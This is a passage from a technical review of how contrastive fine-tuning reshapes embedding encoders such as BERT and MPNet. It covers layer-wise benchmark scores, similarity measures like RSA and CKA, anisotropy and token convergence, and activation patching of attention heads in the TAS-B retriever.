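To counter the bias, Carlsson and colleagues trained two copies of an encoder together. The copies started with identical weights, and training raised the dot product of their vectors when both encoded the same sentence and lowered it when they encoded different ones. On the same 1,379 pairs, BERT-base's rank correlation with the human ratings (times 100) rose from 47.3 to 76.3. When the researchers tracked the scores of all layers during training, the later layers changed most.

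In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) compared layers on 32 tasks from MTEB, a large collection of tests for text embeddings. Their models included BERT, GPT-style decoders and Mamba, which does not use attention. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. Average improvements ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway up. They suggest that middle layers have discarded low-level noise but have not yet specialised in the pretraining task.

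### Layer scores before and after fine-tuning

González-Márquez and colleagues used two scores. The first, nearest-neighbour accuracy, is the share of abstracts whose topic matches the most common topic among their ten closest abstracts. The second is the average score over 19 MTEB tasks.

Fine-tuning barely changed either score in the early layers. The change grew towards the last layers, whether the training pairs came from crops or dropout. Nearest-neighbour accuracy followed the same pattern for models trained and tested on medical abstracts, Reddit posts or StackExchange posts.

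The fine-tuned model's scores formed a U across the layers, with good scores at the embedding layer (the token vectors before any attention), worse scores in the middle layers, and the best scores in the last layers. In base MPNet, the embedding layer had the highest nearest-neighbour accuracy of any layer and almost the highest MTEB average, so fine-tuning mostly improved the last layers. Scores for all-mpnet-base-v2, which was trained from the same base model, also formed a U. Scores rose steeply towards layer 12 on every dataset, though not every dataset showed the U.

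The middle layers score badly, but they may still hold information that the last layers can use to make good vectors. The scores depend mostly on distances between averaged vectors, which may not capture that information. Similarly, a trained classifier got more out of BERT's averaged vectors than cosine similarity did. The embedding layer probably does well because vocabulary alone separates abstracts by topic fairly well. An encoder that González-Márquez and colleagues trained from random weights did not show the U-shaped pattern. Its accuracy rose steadily and levelled off about halfway up the layers, which suggests that the dip in the middle comes from pretraining.

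These curves qualify the earlier finding about middle layers. González-Márquez and colleagues argue that Skean and colleagues tested models that nobody had fine-tuned for embedding, so the results are not very informative about embedding models. BERT and the plain decoders had indeed not been fine-tuned this way, but Skean and colleagues also list LLM2Vec models, which are Llama decoders adapted for embedding. A middle layer may be the best choice in a base model, but after contrastive fine-tuning of an encoder, the best layer is usually at or near the end.

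The best embeddings sometimes come from the second-to-last layer. With dropout pairs, the MTEB average peaked at layer 11 of 12. With crops, the average peaked at layer 12, but the classification and similarity tasks still peaked at layer 11. The last layer may specialise in the contrastive loss and do worse on other tasks as a result, much as it specialises in word prediction during pretraining. Developers of image models often plan for this by adding a few extra layers before the loss and discarding them after training. The best unsupervised version of SimCSE did the same with one small layer.

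Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on every layer of 25 models and found a similar pattern in *Reading Between the Layers*. In two contrastively trained encoders, BGE and one based on MPNet, the median best layer was 92% of the way up, or about layer 11 of 12. In 12 other encoders, it was 73%. This compares different models, not the same model before and after training, so other differences between them may contribute.

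The best layer also depends on the task and pooling rule. On classification tasks with mean pooling, the median best layer of ordinary masked-language-model encoders was only about a third of the way up. Batra and colleagues also conclude that contrastive models peak early under mean pooling, but their figure for this comes from just 12 curves, all for classification with models based on T5, whose architecture differs from BERT's.

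### Measuring change directly

A layer's score can stay the same while its vectors change, so the early layers may have changed even though their scores are flat. Weight distance, representational similarity analysis and centred kernel alignment measure change more directly, but each can miss some changes.

**Weight distance** compares a weight matrix $W$ with its fine-tuned version $W'$:

$$d(W, W') = \frac{\lVert W' - W\rVert_F}{\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

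The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This measure can be computed for each layer separately and without any texts. However, it includes changes that cancel out, such as doubling a head's query weights and halving its key weights, and it doesn't account for whether the changed weights matter for the inputs the network receives.

How much each layer changes also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. González-Márquez and colleagues used Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients. A weight with tiny gradients can therefore move nearly as far as one with large gradients, provided its gradients keep the same sign. At their peak learning rate of 0.00002, a weight would typically move by no more than 0.002 in 100 batches, while weights in BERT-sized encoders are typically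 a few hundredths in size. Small movements can still have a large effect if many weights move together, since each neuron adds up 768 inputs.

**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** compares the patterns of similarity inside two models:

1. Run the same texts through both models and collect the vectors of the same $n$ tokens at the same layer.
2. In each model, compute the cosine similarity between every pair of these vectors.
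3. Compute the correlation between the two lists of similarities.

The result is 1 if the two lists rise and fall together perfectly. Suppose three pairs of tokens have cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in the base model, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 after fine-tuning. The vectors have spread out a great deal, but the correlation is exactly 1. Contrastive training spreads vectors out, so RSA could miss one of its main effects. Measuring anisotropy separately at each layer can detect this spreading.

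**Centred kernel alignment (CKA)** works on whole matrices of vectors. Let $X$ hold one row per text from the base model and $Y$ the matching rows from the fine-tuned model, each with its average row subtracted. In its linear form,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

CKA ranges from 0 to 1, and rotating or rescaling all the vectors together leaves it unchanged. This is useful if only the texts' positions relative to each other matter. But if fine-tuning only rotated the final vectors, CKA would stay at 1 even though the base model's MLM head could no longer predict words from them. CKA also subtracts the average vector, so it would stay at 1 if fine-tuning only removed a large vector that all texts shared, even though their cosine similarities would change.

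CKA also gives most weight to the directions in which vectors vary most. Suppose the vectors have two uncorrelated dimensions with variances of 100 and 1. If fine-tuning keeps the first dimension and replaces the second with an unrelated one with the same variance, CKA is still 0.9999. Yet the second dimension might be the one a later layer uses.

### What these measures found in ordinary fine-tuning

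In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) applied RSA to BERT-base before and after supervised training on three tasks: natural language inference (the MNLI dataset), finding the answer to a question in a passage (the SQuAD dataset), and dependency parsing, which identifies the grammatical links between words. They compared 5,000 tokens at each layer and averaged the results over three separately pretrained copies of BERT.

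In all three models, the layers nearest the input barely changed, but the changes extended further toward the input in some models than in others. On Wikipedia sentences, the MNLI model's layer 11 still had a similarity of 0.84 to the base model. The SQuAD model resembled the base model up to layer 7 and then diverged steeply. The parsing model began to diverge at layer 4 or 5.

The model kept most of its information about language despite the larger changes in its vectors. Merchant and colleagues also trained probes for eight properties, such as parts of speech and whether two phrases refer to the same thing. After MNLI training, the probes' scores fell by 0.2 to 2.2 points, while repeated fine-tuning runs differed by up to 0.7 points. Probes cannot show whether the model used this information.

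The MNLI and SQuAD models also differed more from the base model on examples from the datasets they were fine-tuned on than on Wikipedia sentences. An RSA score for a fine-tuned encoder therefore describes a layer only on the kind of text used to measure it.

The MNLI experiment is the closest of the three to embedding training because Sentence-BERT was trained on the same kind of labels. But BERT processed both sentences together and could compare their words directly, whereas Sentence-BERT encodes each sentence separately and compares only the resulting vectors, so the two objectives could change the encoder to different depths.

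A layer that changes a lot is not necessarily important for the task. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four decoders on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They compared each layer's vectors before and after training and found the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the layers. They also estimated which connections in the fine-tuned models mattered most to the output, using gradients to approximate activation patching. The layers whose attention patterns changed most were often not the ones with the most important connections, and the size of a change was only weakly related to its causal importance.

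Those results concern decoders and ordinary tasks, but the reasoning also applies to embedding models. The fine-tuned model might rely heavily on an early attention head that fine-tuning barely changed. Fine-tuning might also change a late component in ways that have little effect on the text vector.

### Small changes can build up

RSA, CKA and layer scores all compare the output of a layer, which depends on everything below it. Write $F_\ell(h)$ for everything that layer $\ell$ adds to the residual stream when its input is $h$, and mark the fine-tuned versions with a prime. Leaving normalisation aside, the difference $\Delta_\ell = h'_\ell - h_\ell$ between the two models after layer $\ell$ is

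$$\Delta_\ell = \Delta_{\ell-1} + \big[F'_\ell(h'_{\ell-1}) - F_\ell(h'_{\ell-1})\big] + \big[F_\ell(h'_{\ell-1}) - F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})\big]$$

The term $\Delta_{\ell-1}$ is the difference that the layer receives from the previous layer and passes on. The first bracket is how much the layer's new weights change its output for a fixed input. The second is how much the changed input would change the output under the old weights, and it can be large even if training did not change the layer's weights.

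Suppose that in every layer the new weights add 0.01 to the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' outputs, and that the old weights enlarge any incoming difference by 20%. If the differences all point the same way, the total is 0.01 after layer 1, 0.10 after layer 6 and 0.40 after layer 12. Fine-tuning has changed all 12 layers equally, but comparing their outputs would suggest that most of the change is near the end. The differences could also shrink or partly cancel, so the output differences alone do not show how much each layer contributed.

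One way to separate the terms is to give the base and fine-tuned versions of a layer the same input, which isolates the first bracket. Swapping layers between the two checkpoints measures how the changes to a layer's weights affect the final text vector.

The usual explanations for why later layers change more are also uncertain. Merchant and colleagues suggest that gradients shrink as they travel back from the loss, so the early layers learn less. Carlsson and colleagues say the pattern is unsurprising given the low learning rate. But BERT's standard fine-tuning recipe uses Adam, and Carlsson and colleagues used RMSProp. Both optimisers rescale each weight's gradient by its recent size, so small gradients do not by themselves mean small updates. Gradients in the early layers might be noisier, making successive updates cancel out, but layer scores cannot show whether this happens.

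### Training only the last layers

Freezing layers avoids the problem of inherited differences. González-Márquez and colleagues froze the embedding layer and a varying number of the layers above it, then trained the rest on the ICLR abstracts. Training only the last two of MPNet's 12 layers gave almost the same nearest-neighbour accuracy as training all 12. Those two layers contain about 14 million of the model's 110 million weights.

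With the first ten layers frozen, layer 11 receives the same input as in the base model, so all of the improvement must come from changes to layers 11 and 12. The output of layer 10 must already have contained most of what the model needed to group the abstracts by topic. This fits the idea that fine-tuning mainly makes existing information easier to compare.

However, the experiment shows only that changing the last two layers is enough, not that full training works this way. When all layers are free, training might reach a similar score by making small changes lower down, so that the last two layers need to change less. The experiment also doesn't show that the last two layers have to change, because González-Márquez and colleagues froze layers only from the bottom up. Training only layers 5 and 6, for example, might have worked as well.

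Experiments by Merchant and colleagues make this possibility more plausible. When they froze the lower layers of BERT, accuracy on MNLI hardly fell as long as the last two layers could train, while performance on SQuAD dropped clearly once three or fewer layers could train. They also removed the upper layers and fine-tuned the rest. BERT came close to its full accuracy with three layers left on MNLI and five on SQuAD. The early layers can therefore learn much of the MNLI task when the upper layers are removed, even though they barely change when the full model is fine-tuned.

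A freezing experiment could also compare the outputs of layers 11 and 12 between a model in which only those two layers were trained and one in which all 12 were. If full training works mostly by changing the last two layers, each layer's outputs should be similar in both models. Equal accuracy alone would not show whether full training works this way.

### What the model learns in the first minute

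Contrastive fine-tuning works quickly. González-Márquez and colleagues found that the MTEB average rose by about 15 points in the first 100 batches (6,400 pairs of crops), which took about a minute on one GPU, and then levelled off. The 15 is approximate, since their final comparison gives a gain of 12.9 points, from 38.9 to 51.8, for the whole pass through the data.

The gains differed widely between types of task:

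| Type of task | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Similarity ratings | 21.4 |
| Retrieval | 20.0 |
| Clustering | 10.3 |
| Reranking | 10.1 |
| Classification | 2.7 |

Classification gained least. It is the only type of task here that trains a classifier on the vectors, and the others compare the vectors directly. When González-Márquez and colleagues repeated the experiment with BERT and RoBERTa, the average classification score changed by less than 1.5 points in either direction, while retrieval improved by 13.8 and 17.8 points. The base models evidently already contained much of the information that a linear classifier needs, and fine-tuning mainly made the distances between vectors more useful.

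Some of the improvement might come from learning about machine-learning papers. To test this, González-Márquez and colleagues fine-tuned MPNet on an equally large set of Reddit posts and measured nearest-neighbour accuracy on the ICLR abstracts. Accuracy rose by 14.7 points. Training on the ICLR abstracts themselves gave another 5.3 points. Training on arXiv or bioRxiv abstracts, which are more like the ICLR abstracts, also worked better than training on Reddit posts.

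González-Márquez and colleagues call the 14.7 points "sentence adaptation", meaning a general shift towards representing whole texts, and the 5.3 points "domain adaptation". By this estimate, nearly three quarters of the improvement was general. They conjecture that most of the MTEB gain was also general, since that benchmark covers many subjects besides machine learning.

The label "sentence adaptation" describes where the improvement transfers, so it could include several different changes inside the network, such as giving informative words more weight, removing a direction that all text vectors share, or suppressing information that helps only with word prediction. The split also depends on the pair of datasets. Reddit posts and research abstracts share much ordinary English, so some of what counts as general here might not transfer to computer code, for example.

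The speed suggests that the base model already contains most of what the embedding model needs. In 100 batches, Adam can change each weight only slightly, and 6,400 pairs of short texts contain little information about English. Training the same kind of network without pretraining tests this more directly.

### Starting from random weights

González-Márquez and colleagues trained a BERT-base-sized transformer from random weights, using crops from one dataset at a time. In the same way, they trained an embedding table alone, which gives each token one fixed vector, and averaged the vectors. Kurita and colleagues use this simplified encoder in their information-gain theorem. Both models trained for ten passes through the data, compared with one for pretrained MPNet. The table shows each model's nearest-neighbour accuracy, in percent, on the dataset it was trained on.

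| Dataset | Base MPNet | Fine-tuned MPNet | Transformer from random weights | Embedding table only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 37.4 | 58.9 | 57.1 | 57.3 |
| arXiv | 37.8 | 44.2 | 44.3 | 43.4 |
| bioRxiv | 58.6 | 61.8 | 60.6 | 60.7 |
| medRxiv | 43.5 | 52.4 | 44.9 | 49.1 |
| Reddit | 62.6 | 72.0 | 61.8 | 63.6 |
| StackExchange | 39.3 | 45.6 | 45.4 | 45.2 |
| Average | 46.5 | 55.8 | 52.4 | 53.2 |

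On four of the six datasets, both models without pretraining came within two points of fine-tuned MPNet. Without pretraining, the transformer did no better than the embedding table, so on this measure its extra layers added nothing unless pretrained. Pretraining made a clear difference on medRxiv and Reddit.

Pretraining made a much larger difference on other tasks. When González-Márquez and colleagues trained on the ICLR abstracts and tested on MTEB's non-classification tasks, the two models without pretraining scored 13 to 19 points below fine-tuned MPNet. Contrastive training on a small dataset can teach a network which words go together in that dataset, but the ability to compare texts on other subjects came largely from pretraining.

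This weakens the freezing result somewhat, because González-Márquez and colleagues scored the partly frozen models only by nearest-neighbour accuracy on the ICLR abstracts. An embedding table with no layers reaches 57.3% on that test, against 58.9% for the fully fine-tuned MPNet, so the test requires little more than good word vectors. Training only the last two layers might also be enough for MTEB, since most of the general improvement appears so quickly, but confirming this would require evaluating the partly frozen models on MTEB.

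## How do the token vectors change?

Fine-tuning spreads apart the last-layer token vectors of different sentences and draws together those of the same sentence. Xiao and colleagues measured both effects in all-mpnet-base-v2 and in all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a smaller, six-layer model with similar training. Both models use mean pooling. The researchers compared each with its base model, MPNet or MiniLM, on 1,359 sentences from the STS benchmark.

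### Three measurements

Xiao and colleagues measure anisotropy, the tendency of vectors to point in similar directions, as the average cosine between tokens $u$ and $v$ drawn at random from different sentences:

$$A = \mathbb{E}_{u,v}\big[\cos(u,v)\big]$$

Self-similarity compares a word with itself. If $S_x$ is the set of vectors that the word $x$ gets in different sentences, then

$$\mathrm{self}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u,v \in S_x}\big[\cos(u,v)\big]$$

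A low value means that the word's vector depends heavily on context. Intra-sentence similarity compares the $n$ tokens of a sentence with their average $\bar{x}$:

$$\mathrm{intra}(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(x_i, \bar{x})$$

If all of a model's vectors point roughly the same way, the last two measures are high for that reason alone. Xiao and colleagues therefore subtract $A$ from both.

Suppose a model encodes "the guitar" and "the horse" in two dimensions. All the vectors have the same length, so an angle is enough to describe each one:

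| | "the" (guitar) | "guitar" | "the" (horse) | "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0° | 40° | 20° | 60° |
| After training | 0° | 20° | 90° | 110° |

Before training, the four cosines between the two texts average 0.83, which is the anisotropy. The self-similarity of "the" and the intra-sentence similarity are both 0.94, or only 0.11 after subtracting the anisotropy. After training, the anisotropy and the self-similarity of "the" are both 0, and the intra-sentence similarity is 0.98. The token vectors within each text, including the one for "the", now point in nearly the same direction, and that direction differs between the two texts.

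### Changes by layer

In both fine-tuned models, anisotropy almost disappeared at the output. It fell less in the middle layers, and by different amounts in the two models. The vectors also became much shorter, mostly at the output. Average self-similarity changed little, rising slightly in every layer except MPNet's last.

The most striking change was in intra-sentence similarity, which reached 0.834 after adjustment at the output of the fine-tuned MPNet. Xiao and colleagues take this to mean that tokens in the same sentence are 83.4% similar to one another, but that overstates it. The measure compares each token with an average that includes the token itself. For vectors of equal length with an average pairwise cosine of $c$, it equals

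$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\,c}{n}}$$

Seven token vectors at right angles to each other would score 0.38. With seven tokens and anisotropy near zero, a score of 0.834 corresponds to an average pairwise cosine of about 0.64.

Subtracting the anisotropy can also raise the adjusted score without any real convergence. If anisotropy fell from 0.5 to 0 and tokens in the same sentence were never more alike than random ones, the adjusted score for seven tokens would still rise from 0.26 to 0.38. This is far below 0.834, so most of the convergence must be real.

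Other studies found the same effect with different measures. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (Hara, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) compared six embedding models with their base models, BERT and a 12-layer MiniLM, on 1,000 Wikipedia texts. The average cosine between tokens of the same text tended to be higher after fine-tuning, especially in the later layers. *Alleviating Over-smoothing for Unsupervised Sentence Representation* (Chen, Shou and colleagues, 2023) reports that the average cosine between tokens of the same sentence is above 0.9 in the last layer of unsupervised SimCSE.

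### One dimension out of 768

A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so a few large terms can dominate it. Xiao and colleagues calculated how much each dimension contributed to self-similarity at the output. They also removed the most dominant dimension from 1,000 token vectors and checked how well the new pairwise similarities matched the original ones. The last row of the table gives this match as $r^2$, the share of the variation in the original similarities that the new ones explain.

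| | Base MPNet | Fine-tuned MPNet | Base MiniLM | Fine-tuned MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions in total | 768 | 768 | 384 | 384 |
| Share from the top dimension | 54.8% | 0.5% | 8.1% | 0.8% |
| Share from the top three | 74.1% | 1.4% | 16.3% | 2.0% |
| Dimensions needed for half | 1 | 209 | 31 | 121 |
| $r^2$ without the top dimension | 0.386 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.998 |

A dimension can add a lot to every cosine with almost no effect on which tokens look most alike, for example if its value is 10 in every vector. This seems to be the case in base MiniLM, where removing the top dimension had little effect. In base MPNet, the top dimension did affect which tokens looked similar. After fine-tuning, no dimension had this much influence. Removing the top 100 dimensions still left an $r^2$ of 0.92, compared with 0.20 in base MPNet.

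The dominating dimension may also explain part of the change in length, since a vector with one very large number in it is long.

Dominating dimensions help explain why raw BERT vectors did badly with cosine but well with a trained classifier. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested a similar idea on the text vectors of 19 models. In nine models, a single dimension held more than 1% of the total variance. On those nine, comparing only the rank order of the numbers in two vectors beat cosine by 0.053 in Spearman correlation. On the other ten, even the best alternative to cosine gained only 0.001 on average.

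When Parupudi removed the top directions of variance, cosine recovered most of what it had lost on the first group and changed little on the second. This is good but not conclusive evidence that the top directions were the problem, because removing a direction also removes any other information in it. Nine of the ten contrastively trained models were in the second group, all except E5-Mistral. Multilingual BERT was also in the second group, although it had no contrastive training.

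### Do function words follow content words?

Average self-similarity changes only slightly, but the self-similarity of individual tokens changes more, rising for some and falling for others. Xiao and colleagues looked at the 400 most frequent tokens in their sentences. In MPNet, adjusted self-similarity rose most for words such as "onion", "piano", "guitar" and "potato", and fell most for words such as "has", "is", "are" and "was". Across these tokens, the changes in MPNet and MiniLM correlated at over 0.8, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

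Xiao and colleagues conclude that content words determine where a sentence's token vectors converge, and that function words become their "entourage". For example, the vector for "is" would move towards "playing" and "guitar" in "a man is playing guitar", and towards "horse" in a sentence about horses.

The same pattern could arise without any word leading, if every token moved towards the plain average of its sentence. Sentences that contain "guitar" are mostly about music, so their averages are similar and "guitar" would get similar vectors in all of them. Sentences that contain "is" can be about anything, so their averages vary more. "Guitar" would therefore have higher self-similarity than "is" even if both words contributed equally to each average.

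Most fine-tuned models give extra weight to informative words, which supports the entourage explanation, but self-similarity cannot distinguish between the two explanations. A more direct test would replace "guitar" with "piano", then "is" with "was", and measure how far the other words' vectors move after each replacement. Running the same test on the base model would show whether content words already had this influence on other words' vectors before fine-tuning.

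### Temperature, batch size and pooling

To see how training settings affect these patterns, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned base MPNet on 314,000 entailment pairs and saved the model every 200 batches. With good settings, the vectors changed less after the first 200 batches (12,800 pairs), which fits the rapid early gains in benchmark scores.

Temperature had the largest effect. Among the values 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1, higher temperatures gave lower anisotropy, shorter vectors and more similar tokens within a sentence. At 0.001, training made anisotropy worse than in the base model. A higher temperature requires a wider similarity gap to reach the same loss, so training keeps pushing the negatives away for longer. For example, if a sentence has a similarity of 1 to its partner and 0 to the negatives, dividing the gap by a temperature of 0.05 gives 20. At 0.1, the negatives' similarity would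 have to fall to −1 to give the same result.

This seems to conflict with an earlier view about temperature. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2025) cites work on image models for the view that lower temperatures make embeddings more isotropic, meaning more evenly spread over all directions. The two claims may concern different measures. The average cosine depends on all pairs of vectors equally, whereas the uniformity measure depends mostly on the closest pairs, which low temperatures push apart most strongly.

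Batch size mattered much less. At a temperature of 0.05, batches of 16, 64 and 256 all led to similar values by the end.

Anisotropy also fell and token vectors became more similar when Xiao and colleagues used CLS pooling or max pooling, which takes the highest value in each dimension. With CLS pooling, anisotropy fell more slowly and was still falling when training ended. Xiao and colleagues call the similarity between tokens under max pooling "unacceptably" high.

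The token vectors probably converge because every position uses the same weights. If training changes layer 12 so that the CLS position collects the content of the sentence, the changed weights also update the vectors at every other position. The CLS result is evidence against the idea that tokens converge because their average has to match that of the paired text, since CLS pooling uses no average.

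### What brings the tokens together?

Attention must be involved, because it is the only step that moves information between positions. Xiao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes tokens exchange more information through attention. They did not measure attention, but Hara and colleagues measured it in BERT and in GTE-base, an embedding model made from BERT.

Attention can make token vectors more similar even before fine-tuning. Tokens all receive the same vector if each attends equally to every token, but their differences can remain if each attends only to itself. Hara and colleagues combined each layer's attention weights with the matrices that process the values to estimate whether the attention output would be less spread out than the input. They estimated that it would be in every layer of both models, so this kind of mixing is not new in GTE-base.

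The clearer difference was in how much of the original spread survives when the layer adds the attention output $Z$ to its input $H$. Hara and colleagues measured this with the ratio

$$r = \frac{S(H)}{\lVert \mu(H+Z)\rVert^2}$$

where $S$ is the average squared distance of the tokens from their mean, and $\mu$ is the mean. In the last layer, $r$ was close to zero in GTE-base and higher in BERT.

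The ratio can be low because attention has added a strong shared vector to every token. Suppose two tokens enter a layer as (0, 1) and (0, −1). If attention adds (1, 0) to both, they become (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0 and an $r$ of 1. If it adds (3, 0) instead, the cosine is 0.8 and $r$ is 0.11. The difference between the tokens is the same in both cases, so high cosines within a sentence do not prove that the tokens have lost their individual information.

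A low $r$ could also mean that changes in earlier layers had already brought the tokens close together before they entered the layer. The measurements treat all the heads in a layer together, so they cannot show which heads do the mixing or whether fine-tuning changed them. Hara and colleagues do not explain why contrastive training makes tokens converge.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics*, fine-tuned MiniLM on pairs of short questions and then repeated each test sentence 100 times. This raised the similarity between "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" from 0.06 to 0.42. On the STS sentences, repetition made the token vectors of the fine-tuned model more alike and those of the base model less alike. It also brought back some anisotropy in the fine-tuned model, so the even spread held only for texts about as long as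 those in training.

Their explanation is that the repeated text still has only one CLS token, so its share of attention shifts to the words. Suppose a token's attention weights are 0.2 on CLS, 0.5 on "guitar" and 0.3 on "is". With 100 copies of the text, and ignoring word order as they do, the total weights become about 0.00, 0.62 and 0.37. "Guitar" gains more than "is" in absolute terms, but their ratio stays the same. This accounts for why words gain attention at the expense of CLS, but not for why some words dominated in the first place.

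Token vectors may converge without a contrastive loss. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) measured convergence in versions of Llama, a decoder, that allow attention in both directions. Words from the same sentence became more alike in the deeper layers after supervised contrastive training, but they also did so in a version whose only change was bidirectional attention.

### Is isotropy the reason for the better scores?

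Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, argue that it is not. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa with siamese training and mean pooling, using the cosine between the two sentence embeddings in each pair to predict the pair's human similarity rating. They then removed the 12 directions in which the token vectors varied most and measured how well the cosines matched the ratings. In a second version, they grouped the token vectors into 27 clusters and removed 12 directions from each.

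| | BERT before | BERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified vectors | 54.1 | 84.4 | 34.0 | 81.1 |
| Top 12 directions removed | 69.2 | 82.1 | 66.0 | 79.7 |
| Removed within each cluster | 74.0 | 64.4 | 73.9 | 61.0 |

Both methods made the vectors more isotropic, which helped the base models a great deal. Removing 12 directions from BERT's vectors, with no training, gave about half the improvement of fine-tuning, and the cluster version gave two thirds. For RoBERTa, the figures were 68% and 85%. Correcting the geometry can therefore account for much, but not all, of the benefit of fine-tuning on this benchmark.

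In the fine-tuned models, the same corrections lowered the scores. Rajaee and Pilehvar conclude that the dominant directions now hold information about similarity. Removing the 700 weakest of BERT's 768 directions lowered the score by only 1.5 points, which supports this. But removing the top 12 lowered it by only 2.3 points, so the model does not depend on those 12 alone. The large drop in the cluster version suggests that the clusters had changed. Frequent and rare words occupied separate regions in the base models, and this separation faded after fine-tuning.

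Rajaee and Pilehvar also found that the fine-tuned vectors were still highly anisotropic, whereas Xiao and colleagues found almost no anisotropy at the output. The training differed, since predicting ratings does not push each text away from a whole batch of others. The measures differed as well. Rajaee and Pilehvar used

$$I = \frac{\min_u F(u)}{\max_u F(u)}, \qquad F(u) = \sum_i e^{u^\top w_i}$$

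where the $w_i$ are token vectors and $u$ runs over their principal directions. A value of 1 means perfect isotropy. Fine-tuning raised it from 0.000011 to 0.0041 in BERT, an increase of several hundred times that still left it close to zero.

This measure compares the two most extreme directions, while the average cosine can miss uneven spread. If half of all vectors are (10, 1) and half are (−10, 1), the average cosine is about 0.01, although nearly all the variation is in one dimension. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) reports near-zero cosines in GPT-2, even though the model is anisotropic. However, $I$ depends on the length of the vectors, so shortening them all would raise it without changing any cosine.

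A third measure, IsoScore, measures how evenly the variance is spread across all directions, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Wikipedia texts, Tsukagoshi and Sasano found scores of 0.10 for mean-pooled BERT-large, 0.16 for unsupervised SimCSE and 0.20 for E5-large. These scores are for text vectors, not token vectors, but they suggest that contrastive training may remove the direction that all vectors share while leaving the remaining variation very uneven, which would reconcile the two studies.

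More isotropy is not always better. Tsukagoshi and Sasano tested models that take a task instruction and found that instructions for classification and clustering gave less isotropic vectors than those for retrieval and similarity. In ordinary fine-tuning, *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) found that reducing isotropy improved performance. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) made text vectors more alike by repeating the same sentence, which did little harm to retrieval, and by joining different sentences, which did a lot of harm. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) describes the link between isotropy and performance as complex and not yet causally established.

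The benefit of convergence within a sentence is equally uncertain. Across 12 models, Hara and colleagues found that those with less spread among their token vectors tended to have higher MTEB scores, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between spread and score. Four of the 12 were base models, which we would expect to have more spread and lower scores, so the correlation may largely reflect whether a model had been fine-tuned.

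Chen and colleagues treat convergence as a fault. They trained SimCSE with each sentence's own vector from an earlier layer as an extra negative. Token vectors in the last two layers became less alike, and the average score on seven similarity datasets rose from 76.25 to 77.90. The extra negatives may have helped in some other way, but the result shows that a model can improve while its token vectors converge less.

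## Which attention heads build the embedding, and did fine-tuning create them?

If the CLS vector is the embedding, some attention heads must carry the text's content to the CLS position. Researchers have identified candidate heads in several dense retrievers, but they tested only fine-tuned models, so it is unclear which of these heads fine-tuning changed.

### Patching one document's activations into another

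Most of these studies use activation patching. In a language model, researchers usually measure how a patch changes the probability of a word. An embedding model doesn't output word probabilities, so *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* (Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff, 2024) measures the change in a document's ranking score, which is the dot product of the document and query vectors.

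Take the query "average snowfall nyc" and the document "The average snowfall is 75 cm per year in NYC." The test has three runs:

1. Add the filler word "a" to the end of the document, run the model and record the score. This is the baseline.
2. Add "snowfall" instead, run the model, record the score and save the output of every attention head.
3. Run the baseline document again, but replace one head's output with the saved one. Let the rest of the network continue from there and record the new score.

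The filler keeps the two documents the same length, so every position in one has a counterpart in the other. Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu (2025), in *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models*, write the effect of the patch as

$$\text{effect} = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{perturbed}} - s_{\text{baseline}}}$$

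where "perturbed" refers to the document with the added query word. If the baseline scores 100, the perturbed document 102 and the patched run 101.5, the effect is 0.75. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it restored the whole difference. Repeating the third run for every head gives a map of the model. Researchers can also patch a whole layer, or the residual stream at a single position.

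*How to use and interpret activation patching*, a practical guide, warns that copying activations from the intact input into the altered one is not equivalent to doing the reverse. Suppose two heads carry the same signal and either is enough to raise the score. Copying either head's output from the higher-scoring run into the lower-scoring one raises the score, but copying just one head's output in the other direction has no effect because the second head still carries the signal. Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff always patch from the document they expect to score higher, so their method finds heads that can raise a score, including heads the model could do without.

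### Repeated words in TAS-B

Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff applied the method to TAS-B, a retriever made from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT with 6 layers of 12 heads each. TAS-B encodes queries and documents separately and uses the CLS vector as the embedding. They tested how TAS-B follows the old search rule that, of two equally long documents, the one with more occurrences of a query word should rank higher.

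They began with about 6,800 queries from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches and passages, and retrieved the top 100 documents for each. They added a randomly chosen query word to each document, scored all the documents again and kept the 100 queries with the largest average change in score. This removes cases where the random word was something like "the", which hardly affects the score, but the results therefore describe the queries to which TAS-B responds most strongly.

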